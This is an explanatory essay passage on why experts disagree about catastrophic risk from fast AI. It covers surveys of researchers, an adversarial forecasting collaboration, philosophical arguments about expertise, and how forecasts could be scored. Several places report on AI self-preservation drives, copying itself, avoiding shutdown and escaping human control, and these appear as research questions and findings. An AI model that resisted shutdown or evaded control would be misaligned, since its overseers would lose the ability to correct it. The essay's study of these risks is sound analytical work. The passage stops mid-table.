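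Both answers show that thousands of active researchers don't dismiss the danger, but neither 5% nor 10% is a reliable estimate of its likelihood, because people who had worked out a probability wouldn't be swayed this much by a few words. The respondents also weren't asked about thinking speed, so any view they had on fast AI is mixed up with their views on everything else that might go wrong.

Even careful people can misread the answers to such questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, runs a regular panel of AI experts. It asked them what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%. The institute first published this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then changed it after a reader objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. The difference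 matters because the average would also be 23% if every panellist were certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, and so certain that most would not.

A median can also hide a wide spread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives an example from the same panel. In 2025, panel members estimated how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems worth a million dollars each. A quarter of the members put the likelihood at 81% and another quarter at only 30%, even though a question about an agreed list of mathematical problems is far more clearly defined than one about the fate of humanity.

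### Do the sceptics know less about the arguments?

Yampolskiy thinks many sceptics simply haven't read the literature. Severin Field tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth in AI safety. They rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and then how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is a higher standard than human-level AI.

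| Average agreement with the statement | Safety | Academic | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

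The safety researchers differ from everyone else on whether people can build AGI, what it would aim for and whether anyone could stop it. Field describes two clusters of opinion: one sees AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The two clusters partly agree, since 77% of all respondents said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% also said those risks were overstated, so some respondents must have agreed with both statements.

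As Yampolskiy would predict, the respondents who knew least about AI safety also worried least. Of those who knew the idea of scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the others. And 63% of respondents had never heard of, or knew only the name of, instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from rejecting it.

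There are several reasons to doubt that unfamiliarity with AI safety ideas leads experts to think the risks are overstated. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. And people can understand the idea without knowing the term, since 51% agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation, which is most of what instrumental convergence means.

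The safety column also seems to be based on only seven researchers' answers, since all its averages are multiples of one-seventh. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

Field also ran a small experiment that bears on this explanation. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. A short text can't convey a whole literature, and only 87 people completed this part of the survey. Still, if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should probably have had more effect.

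### What happens when the two sides talk

The best-known disagreement is among Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for the work on neural networks that today's AI is built on. Hinton has put the chance that AI kills everyone at above 50%. Bengio has spoken of around a 20% chance of catastrophe. LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, has called talk of existential risk "complete B.S." Ignorance can't explain the split, because the three have the same credentials, worked on the same methods and have heard each other's arguments many times. Their prize is good evidence of expertise on the first part of the fast-AI question, but much weaker evidence of expertise on the other four, where they mostly differ.

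In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute studied what happens when people on both sides work through their disagreement properly. It was following up on a tournament from the year before, which had found a large gap between specialists and general forecasters. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, published in 2024, describes the project. The researchers recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended the worried group, who were all domain specialists. The sceptics were two domain specialists and nine superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

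For eight weeks the sceptics and the worried participants read, argued online and met by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end, the worried group's median had fallen to 20% and the sceptics' had risen to 0.12%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

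The researchers also asked the participants for cruxes, questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change somebody's mind. To measure how good a crux is, they asked each participant how likely a "yes" was and what they would believe after each answer. Take someone who starts at 25% and gives a question a 20% chance of coming out "yes". If she would then fall to 6.2%, she has to rise to 29.7% after a "no", because the two possibilities must average out at the 25% she has now:

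0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The further apart a forecaster's estimates would be after the two possible answers to a question, the more she could learn from it. One of the best cruxes for both sides was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The two sides could therefore agree on what to watch for but still expected to disagree after seeing it.

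The participants did agree on the first part of the fast-AI question. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that, by 2100, AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about what would come after that:

- how long AI would take to get from there to abilities far beyond human ones
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction
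- whether killing everyone would still be hard for an advanced AI
- how well society would respond

The last three match the parts about aims, what speed would allow and response. Thinking speed matters most to the question of how long the next step would take, and the two groups disagreed widely on it. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

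The two groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, through extinction, population collapse or very low well-being. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Much of their disagreement is therefore about how fast things will happen.

The two groups disagreed because they started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The worried group was also readier to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see a dangerous ability demonstrated. These are the differences in priors that Cowen described, and 80 hours of discussion barely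 changed them. The project had only 22 participants, all picked because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how common each view is among experts. It is better evidence that more discussion wouldn't lead the two groups to agree.

### Why the gap is so hard to close

In 2023 Nielsen wrote that people seemed to be choosing sides on AI risk by "vibe, tribe, power, and self-interest", because the arguments on both sides were too weak to force anyone to change their mind. He compared this with physics, where experiments forced people to accept that moving clocks run slow, however absurd it sounded. By 2025 he put more weight on sincere differences in assumptions. Many people imagine the danger as a rogue AI, find this far-fetched and dismiss the whole subject. Nielsen thinks the greater danger is that an obedient AI will help somebody discover a cheap way to kill billions of people, which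 could happen even if AI never goes rogue.

The two explanations are compatible, and one finding from the collaboration supports the earlier one. For both groups, a highly informative question about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is probably sensible, because a trusted colleague who changes sides must have learned something, but the finding would look the same if people were just following their friends.

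Nielsen also gives three reasons why the arguments stay weak:

1. The best way to prove that a catastrophe is possible is to describe exactly how to cause one, and doing so would make it more likely.
2. A really convincing warning would make people change course, and then the catastrophe wouldn't happen.
3. If a human can describe the route to disaster in detail, it doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find it.

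He says these obstacles would exist whether the danger was real or "total baloney". That seems right, so the vagueness of the warnings is poor evidence against them and no evidence for them.

Part of the numerical gap may also come from different ways of expressing ignorance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. You know that one of the six sides has a star and that two don't, but you haven't seen the other three. If you count only the side you know has a star, your probability of rolling one is 1/6. If you count every side that might have one, it is 4/6. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* recommends reporting both numbers, the first as Belief and the second as Plausibility, because uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. Two people who know the same things about fast AI might therefore give very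 different probabilities if one counts only the dangers that somebody has demonstrated and the other counts every danger that nobody has ruled out.

When people from different camps sign something together, it tends to claim little. In 2023, more than 300 AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no probability and no explanation of how extinction would happen. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 is far longer. Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts contributed and some 30 countries backed it. The experts agreed that the AI systems of the time lacked the abilities to escape human control for good, that some of those abilities were improving, and that experts disagree about how likely such an escape is.

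### Does disagreement mean there are no experts?

Jennifer Lackey, a philosopher at Northwestern University, discusses an argument that it does. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement* she reconstructs it from work on moral questions, but it would apply equally well to AI:

1. Two people are peers on a question if they regard each other as equally likely to be wrong about it.
2. When peers disagree, neither has a good reason to prefer their own answer, so it is irrational to cling to it.
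3. A belief that someone holds irrationally isn't knowledge.
4. Experts in a domain must have knowledge of it.
5. So a domain full of disagreement between peers has no experts.

Lackey describes two ways people who disagree could still be experts. They may disagree about the main question but agree about what the evidence is and which considerations matter, which makes them experts in Goldman's weak sense. Or perhaps experts don't need knowledge, so long as what they tell people is reliably true. A very modest doctor might doubt all her diagnoses, and so not know they are right, even though nearly all of them are. On that view too, one side of the AI debate might already contain real experts.

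A simpler objection in the case of AI is that the two sides don't regard each other as peers. Yampolskiy thinks the sceptics haven't done the reading, and Cowen thinks intellectuals talk themselves into believing in doom. Each side believes the other is more likely to be wrong, so the argument doesn't apply to them. But this is little help to an outsider who can't tell which side is better placed to judge.

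The weaker version of the argument is that experts may exist but nobody can identify them. Identifying them requires an independent, undisputed check on who is getting things right, and there isn't one for fast AI. Lackey accepts that this would be a decisive objection if experts were authorities, whose word replaces all of a listener's own reasons. Defenders of the authority view argue that anyone who mixes their own judgement with that of a better judge will only make things worse. They cite an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. Rats always bet on green and are right 75% of the time. People try to match the pattern, bet on green three times out of four, and are right only 62.5% of the time.

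Lackey replies that listeners could do as well as the rats by giving the expert's word a great deal of weight. They could do better by ignoring the expert when the advice is obviously crazy, which they can notice only if they keep their own reasons. The argument for behaving like the rats also assumes that somebody has counted the flashes, and nobody has such a count for forecasts of catastrophe from fast AI.

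Lackey proposes treating experts as advisers. In court, for example, both sides call expert witnesses, and the jury weighs their testimony along with the other evidence. Advisers have to be able to explain their reasoning. Lackey imagines an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. The oncologist hasn't seen any of the test results and is relying on what a trusted colleague told her. She may know that the diagnosis is true, but she can't answer the patient's questions, so she shouldn't simply assert it as an expert. By this standard, an AI laboratory employee who repeats the office's usual estimate of doom isn't speaking as an expert, even if the estimate came from senior colleagues.

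This helps outsiders who can't tell whether Hinton or LeCun is right. They can still judge who explains the issues clearly, answers objections and admits uncertainty, and they can learn from the disagreement itself. But it gives up much of what people wanted from experts. Lackey says reliability still matters for an adviser, and nobody can check how reliable an adviser is on fast AI.

### Is disagreement a warning sign?

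Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, argue in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, that this much disagreement about how a machine works is a sign of an immature field. Usually that would be reassuring. While physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near building a nuclear bomb, because a bomb only works if its designers understand it. But companies can grow more capable AI systems without understanding how they work inside. Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine physicists who could grow bombs this way, and who kept producing larger explosions while still disagreeing about the basic principles. If two thirds of the most honoured physicists said the radiation would kill people far away, and the other third called this ridiculous, Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody should take comfort from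 the lack of consensus.

The argument succeeds against people who say there can't be much danger because experts disagree about it. Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge that disagreement doesn't establish their own thesis and that readers have to judge the arguments. But the comparison helps their side in one respect, because the imaginary physicists have already produced explosions, so everyone knows the devices can kill. The real experts' disagreement includes whether AI could kill everyone.

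A sceptic can reply that the field's immaturity is an equally good reason to doubt confident warnings. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says its research leaders would put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. If AI is at the stage of alchemy, it's hard to see how anyone could know that, since alchemists were wrong about poisons as well as cures.

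The institute's supporters have a partial answer, which is that builders who don't understand a machine are more likely to get one that doesn't do what they want. That is a reason to expect failures, but predicting extinction also requires claims about how capable the AI would be, how fast it would act and whether anyone could stop it. Confidence in those claims is harder to justify because the field is immature.

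The same reply applies to very confident reassurance. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration ended at 0.12%, or odds of more than 800 to 1 against a catastrophe by 2100, whereas 90% means odds of only 9 to 1 in favour. An immature science of AI can't justify odds of 800 to 1. The sceptics could say that they based theirs on the long record of a world that changes slowly and a species that has survived every upheaval so far. How much that record counts depends on whether a mind far faster than ours would be one more upheaval or something without precedent, and the experts have no agreed way of settling that.

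## Why is there no settled track record?

People who can't follow the arguments in a dispute can sometimes choose a side by checking how each side's earlier predictions turned out. A track record is a set of past predictions that were clear enough to score and whose outcomes are known. Weather forecasters build one within months. Nobody has a track record on catastrophe from fast AI, and waiting a few more years won't produce one.

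### How to score a forecast

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on 100 different days and it rains on about 20 of them, she is well calibrated. But where it rains on half of all days, someone could be well calibrated by saying 50% every morning, without knowing which days will be wet.

The Brier score separates the two. Take the probability *p* that a forecaster gave and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score for that forecast is (*p* − *o*)², and the forecaster's overall score is the average. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose Ann always says 50% and Ben looks at the sky:

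| Day | Rain? (o) | Ann's p | Ann's score | Ben's p | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Wednesday | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| Thursday | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Average | | | 0.25 | | 0.075 |

Ben does much better because he gave higher probabilities to the days when it rained. Four days aren't enough to rule out luck, so a useful record needs many questions, including some about events that end up happening.

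### Two forecasters and a catastrophe that doesn't come

Suppose one forecaster gives catastrophe from AI a 10% chance over some period and a sceptic gives it 0.4%. (The two sides in the 2023 collaboration were further apart, at 20% and 0.12%.) If the period ends without a catastrophe, the worried forecaster's Brier score is 0.01 and the sceptic's is 0.000016. Both scores look very good next to Ann's, even though the worried forecaster put the risk 25 times higher than the sceptic did.

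Suppose you trusted the two equally at the start. To update, multiply your trust in each by the probability they gave to what actually happened, which was 90% for the worried forecaster and 99.6% for the sceptic, and rescale so that the results add up to 100%:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.996) = 47%

Your trust has moved from 50–50 to 47% against 53%. Each further quiet period multiplies the odds in the sceptic's favour by 0.996/0.9, or about 1.107. Odds of 19 to 1, which amount to 95% confidence, would take

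ln 19 / ln 1.107 ≈ 29 periods.

Twenty-nine periods would take 290 years if each lasted a decade, and over 2,000 years if each lasted from now to 2100, the usual horizon for these forecasts.

Even 290 uneventful years wouldn't properly test the forecasts, because the calculation assumes independent periods with the same risk in each. Decades before human-level AI exists don't count, since both forecasters expected nothing to happen in the 1990s. Decades after a safe arrival are weaker evidence than they seem, because whatever made the first decade safe will probably make the second safe too. A proper test would require 29 separate worlds, each building human-level AI for the first time.

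A catastrophe would settle the matter much faster. It would multiply the odds in favour of the worried forecaster by 25 (0.10/0.004) after a single period.

### Extinction, conditions and moving targets

If the catastrophe is extinction, though, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Every extinction forecast that anyone scores will therefore have *o* = 0, and someone who always says 0% will have a perfect record. Survivors would see the same outcomes whether the risk had been tiny or they had been very lucky.

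Forecasts of smaller catastrophes avoid this problem because survivors could score them. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a survey of its expert panel in May and June, defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

But those forecasts were conditional. The median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. At most one of those conditions will come true, so at most one of the forecasts can be scored. That means nobody can check the fivefold difference between them, which a government deciding whether to slow AI down would most like to know. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's forecast of "upward of 90%" applies unless governments respond aggressively and soon. If humanity survives, people can still dispute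 whether the response was aggressive enough to make that forecast inapplicable.

Vague wording causes similar arguments, but a definition precise enough to score can make the answer less useful. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, give an example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The forecasting website Metaculus asked whether there would be "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and made the question scorable by defining parity as performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. More than 1,300 forecasters together put the probability at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but thought the definition so watered down that the answer meant little for policy. A richer definition makes the outcome hard to judge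 again. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that even after someone had built AGI, people might not know it.

A precisely worded forecasting question can also exclude the event people cared about. The 2026 panel put even odds on the United States, Britain or the European Union restricting the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, just after the survey closed, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

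Finally, AI systems keep changing, so someone who predicted the chatbots of 2023 very well has a record only on those chatbots. If AI begins to do most of the work of improving AI, the patterns that made those predictions possible might stop holding. Narayanan expects AI to change society gradually, but in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers, he says his framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself. The question of the risk from AI that thinks much faster than humans is about what happens after roughly that kind of discontinuity.

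### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay contains the best-known argument that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is more than a guess, and that none of them works for this risk.

Forecasters can estimate a risk from similar past cases, as an insurer does when it estimates your risk of a car accident from the accidents of similar drivers. People have compared extinction from AI to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't tell from any of these whether anyone could build a superintelligent AI, or lose control of one.

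A forecaster can also calculate from a tested theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory of technological progress or government. A reader commenting on the essay pointed to another difference. Asteroids would arrive whatever people did, so it makes sense to ask how high the risk is if nobody acts. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable to sell them, and it's unclear which of those efforts a forecaster should leave out.

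That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, backed by a record on other questions. A good record on elections would be no reason to believe someone who predicted that aliens will land within a year, because the two subjects are too different. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a record is about as little help in judging forecasts of extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that ordinary forecasting records can't show whether someone exaggerates rare risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and on those her Brier score is worse by at most 0.0001. Averaged over all events, the gap is less than one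 millionth, which is tiny compared with the effect of luck. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred million.

Those huge numbers depend on the two forecasters predicting different events. If they answered the same questions, luck would affect both equally wherever they agreed, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough, including about 1,000 on events with a chance below 1%. That is a large number but not an absurd one, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call such a bias undetectable. Their point about AI still holds, because passing the test on rare fires and floods would be no evidence of skill at forecasting AI.

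The estimates look like guesses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. With these medians in place of 10% and 0.4%, the test above would take about 110 periods instead of 29. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the participants' written explanations were speculation of the kind anyone might offer, with no quantitative models behind it.

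The tournament's organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to score the forecasts, so they rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. This method, reciprocal scoring, had done as well as ordinary scoring on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. It works if people who try harder get closer to the truth and have no easier way to guess what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that either condition holds for AI, because there is little evidence to work from and forecasters can now easily copy the tournament's published medians. Forecasters in the next tournament might therefore agree only because they had read the earlier results.

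They conclude that a government must justify restricting what people may do, and that an unsupported probability estimate does not justify it. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, repeats this argument and adds that it is unclear whether many AI policies would help or hurt, so a cost-benefit calculation would fail even if somebody knew the probability of extinction. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay for the same institute, they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted before any harm has occurred, but say it needs a stronger justification than a response to observed harm does.

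### In defence of guesses

In the 2024 Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that it makes sense to give a probability to something that can happen only once. People are very unlikely to reach either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, but reaching Andromeda is less likely because it would require new physics. Percentages can express that difference, which is lost if both are just called "very unlikely". Giving a precise number also doesn't imply precise knowledge. The right probability of heads is 50% for a fair coin, but also for an event you know nothing about except that somebody has randomly labelled its two possible outcomes heads and tails.

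Alexander also points out that people who frequently use probabilities are well calibrated, even on one-off events like elections and impeachments. This is good evidence that single events can have useful probabilities. But those questions were soon resolved, so it is weak support for anyone's estimate for AI, and Alexander is less confident in his AI estimates than in his estimates for a Mars landing. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him in principle, so the main dispute is about what governments should do with the numbers.

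Defenders of probabilities have a stronger reply here. They can say that a decision may imply a probability even if nobody states it, and that stating it lets others question it. Suppose a government decides that a measure certain to prevent a $10 trillion disaster isn't worth its $10 billion cost. The government is acting as if the chance of the disaster is below one in a thousand.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have unstated estimates of the risk. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies that an optimist's estimate would be near 0.015%. They also wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and a reader asked how they could know this if the uncertainty was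 as deep as they claimed.

Their answer is to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whether the danger is large or negligible. That works for cheap measures, and no one has to agree on a probability. It doesn't work for an expensive measure that makes sense only if the risk is high, because rejecting it means acting as if the risk is low. Their other argument, that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom should carry the burden of proof, doesn't depend on how good the forecasts are. It is a political view, and someone could accept it while thinking that 10% was a reasonable guess.

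Critics have also questioned whether Narayanan and Kapoor avoid reference classes themselves. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that they move from claiming that AI's effects will arrive gradually to claiming that AI is continuous with past technologies. The objection has merit because electricity is also a reference class, and choosing it makes catastrophe look unlikely, much as choosing extinct mammals makes it look likely.

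### What could people score instead?

A proxy question is one that people can score soon and use in place of one they can't. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend forecasting AI's milestones and economic effects, where a good record is some evidence of future skill.

Many clear and important proxy questions are of little or no use for choosing between forecasters. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. If it happens, someone who had trusted the two medians equally would shift to 47% for the experts and 53% for the superforecasters, as small a change as when the catastrophe failed to come. On the question of restricting a release by 2030, both medians were 50%, so neither outcome could favour either group.

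A proxy has to be a question the rival forecasters disagree on. Suppose the worried forecaster gives some event a 60% chance and the sceptic gives it 20%. If it happens, someone who trusted both equally should now trust the worried forecaster 75% and the sceptic 25%. Three such events, if independent, would shift the odds to 27 to 1 in the worried forecaster's favour, a bigger shift than 29 quiet periods could produce.

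Self-improvement may currently be the best candidate for a testable disagreement. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario of rapid progress *AI 2027*, named it as its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. The group expects AI to start repeatedly improving itself within two to ten years and to become vastly more capable as a result. Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles outside the AI, in building and deploying it, to prevent that. The two camps could therefore give very different probabilities to a sharp acceleration in AI progress by 2035, once they had agreed how to measure it.

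To build a track record, experts would have to make predictions before events happen, because interpretations offered afterwards can't be scored. For example, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, read this year's incidents as support for their view that problems show up early, while much of the AI safety community read the same incidents as a crisis.

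Skill at forecasting a proxy also has to carry over to the real question. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a 2021 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, was eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society. A good record of forecasting benchmarks may therefore be weak evidence that someone can predict whether governments would respond in time. A proxy is more informative when the same causes affect both its answer and the answer to the real question.

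For the fast-AI question, one such cause is *p*, the share of a project that consists of thought. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will gather evidence on self-improvement and on the bottlenecks between what AI can do and what it changes. People could measure these bottlenecks long before anyone builds a mind a million times faster than ours. If thinking became ten times faster, a careful study could distinguish a *p* of 0.9 from one of 0.99. No realistic study could distinguish 0.999 from 0.999999, because the projects would finish 9.9 and 10.0 times faster. At a millionfold speed-up, however, that difference in *p* would matter enormously.

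## How have predictions about AI turned out so far?

People have been predicting what AI will be able to do, and by when, for nearly seventy years. Many of those dates have passed, so those predictions can be checked, but nobody can yet check forecasts of catastrophe from fast AI.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, made some of the earliest forecasts. In a 1957 lecture they announced that the world now had machines "that think, that learn, and that create", which would in time handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. They predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967, but Deep Blue didn't beat Kasparov until 1997. The Conversable Economist blog post *1957: When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) remarks on how much these very well-informed men expected within about ten years. In the 1960s Simon, who later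 won both the Turing Award and the Nobel Prize in economics, predicted that machines would be capable within twenty years of any work a man can do (quoted in *This week in The History of AI*).

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his predictions about AI on the growth of computing power. In 1988 he expected human-level AI around 2010. In a 1995 interview archived by Elon University, he said that by around 2040 robots would do every job at least as well as people. In *When will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he expected affordable machines to match the brain's intellectual abilities by the 2020s. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that by 2010 human-sized robots with minds something like a lizard's would vacuum, dust and take out the garbage.

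The predictions for 2010 did not come true. Some homes had robot vacuum cleaners by then, but none had a machine that could also dust and carry out the rubbish. His forecast for the 2020s has about three years left and looks far more sensible now than it did in 2010. Computing power did keep growing, but the date of human-level AI also depends on how much computing power a mind needs. That amount depends on how well the designers understand what they are building, and nobody has a trend line for their understanding.

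People tend to quote bold predictions, so failures like these can make AI researchers seem more over-optimistic than they were. Open Philanthropy (2016) did find a lot of over-optimism in the field's first published predictions, and suggests that some researchers expected to learn how human thinking works within a few years. But when the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed British and American specialists in 1973, almost all of them thought human-level computing was more than twenty years away. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, reports that their answers were roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and longer.

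Until human-level AI arrives, only forecasts that put it too early can fail, so the record is also lopsided for a reason unrelated to anyone's judgement. A forecast that it would arrive by 1980 failed when 1980 passed, but a forecast that it won't arrive before 2100 can't fail unless it arrives sooner.

### Do experts give better dates than other people?

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. For 95 of these, they identified a single year in which the predictor expected human-level AI. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which contradicts an old joke that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found more support for the joke that AI is always about twenty years away, since 34 of the 95 predictions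 put it 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern.

The paper's most striking finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. This was a mistake, as Katja Grace of AI Impacts explained in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* (2016). The database had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for the method behind each prediction, in which one possible entry was "expert authority". So an expert who built a model counted as a non-expert, and a non-expert who relied on experts' opinions counted as an expert. Moravec was in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then compared predictions by what the predictors did for a living:

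| Predictor | Put AI 10–25 years ahead | Put AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although the data are sparse. The table compares their forecasts only with each other, so it can't show which group is more accurate. People who think general AI is close are more likely to work on it, which would produce the top row even if they had no special knowledge. AI Impacts lists this as one of only two substantial biases it knows of in AI predictions. The other is that optimistic forecasts are more likely to be published. It guesses that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative.

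A follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), concluded that experts tend to be overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement. Moravec's curve at least let other people see where he might be wrong.

### Two surveys, six years apart

Forecasts of specific abilities are easier to check than forecasts of human-level AI. In 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel, and in 2022 it asked a new sample of researchers the same questions. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article for the magazine Asterisk, Alexander graded both sets of answers. The dates below are the years by which the median researcher thought success was as likely as not.

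| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Reached, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
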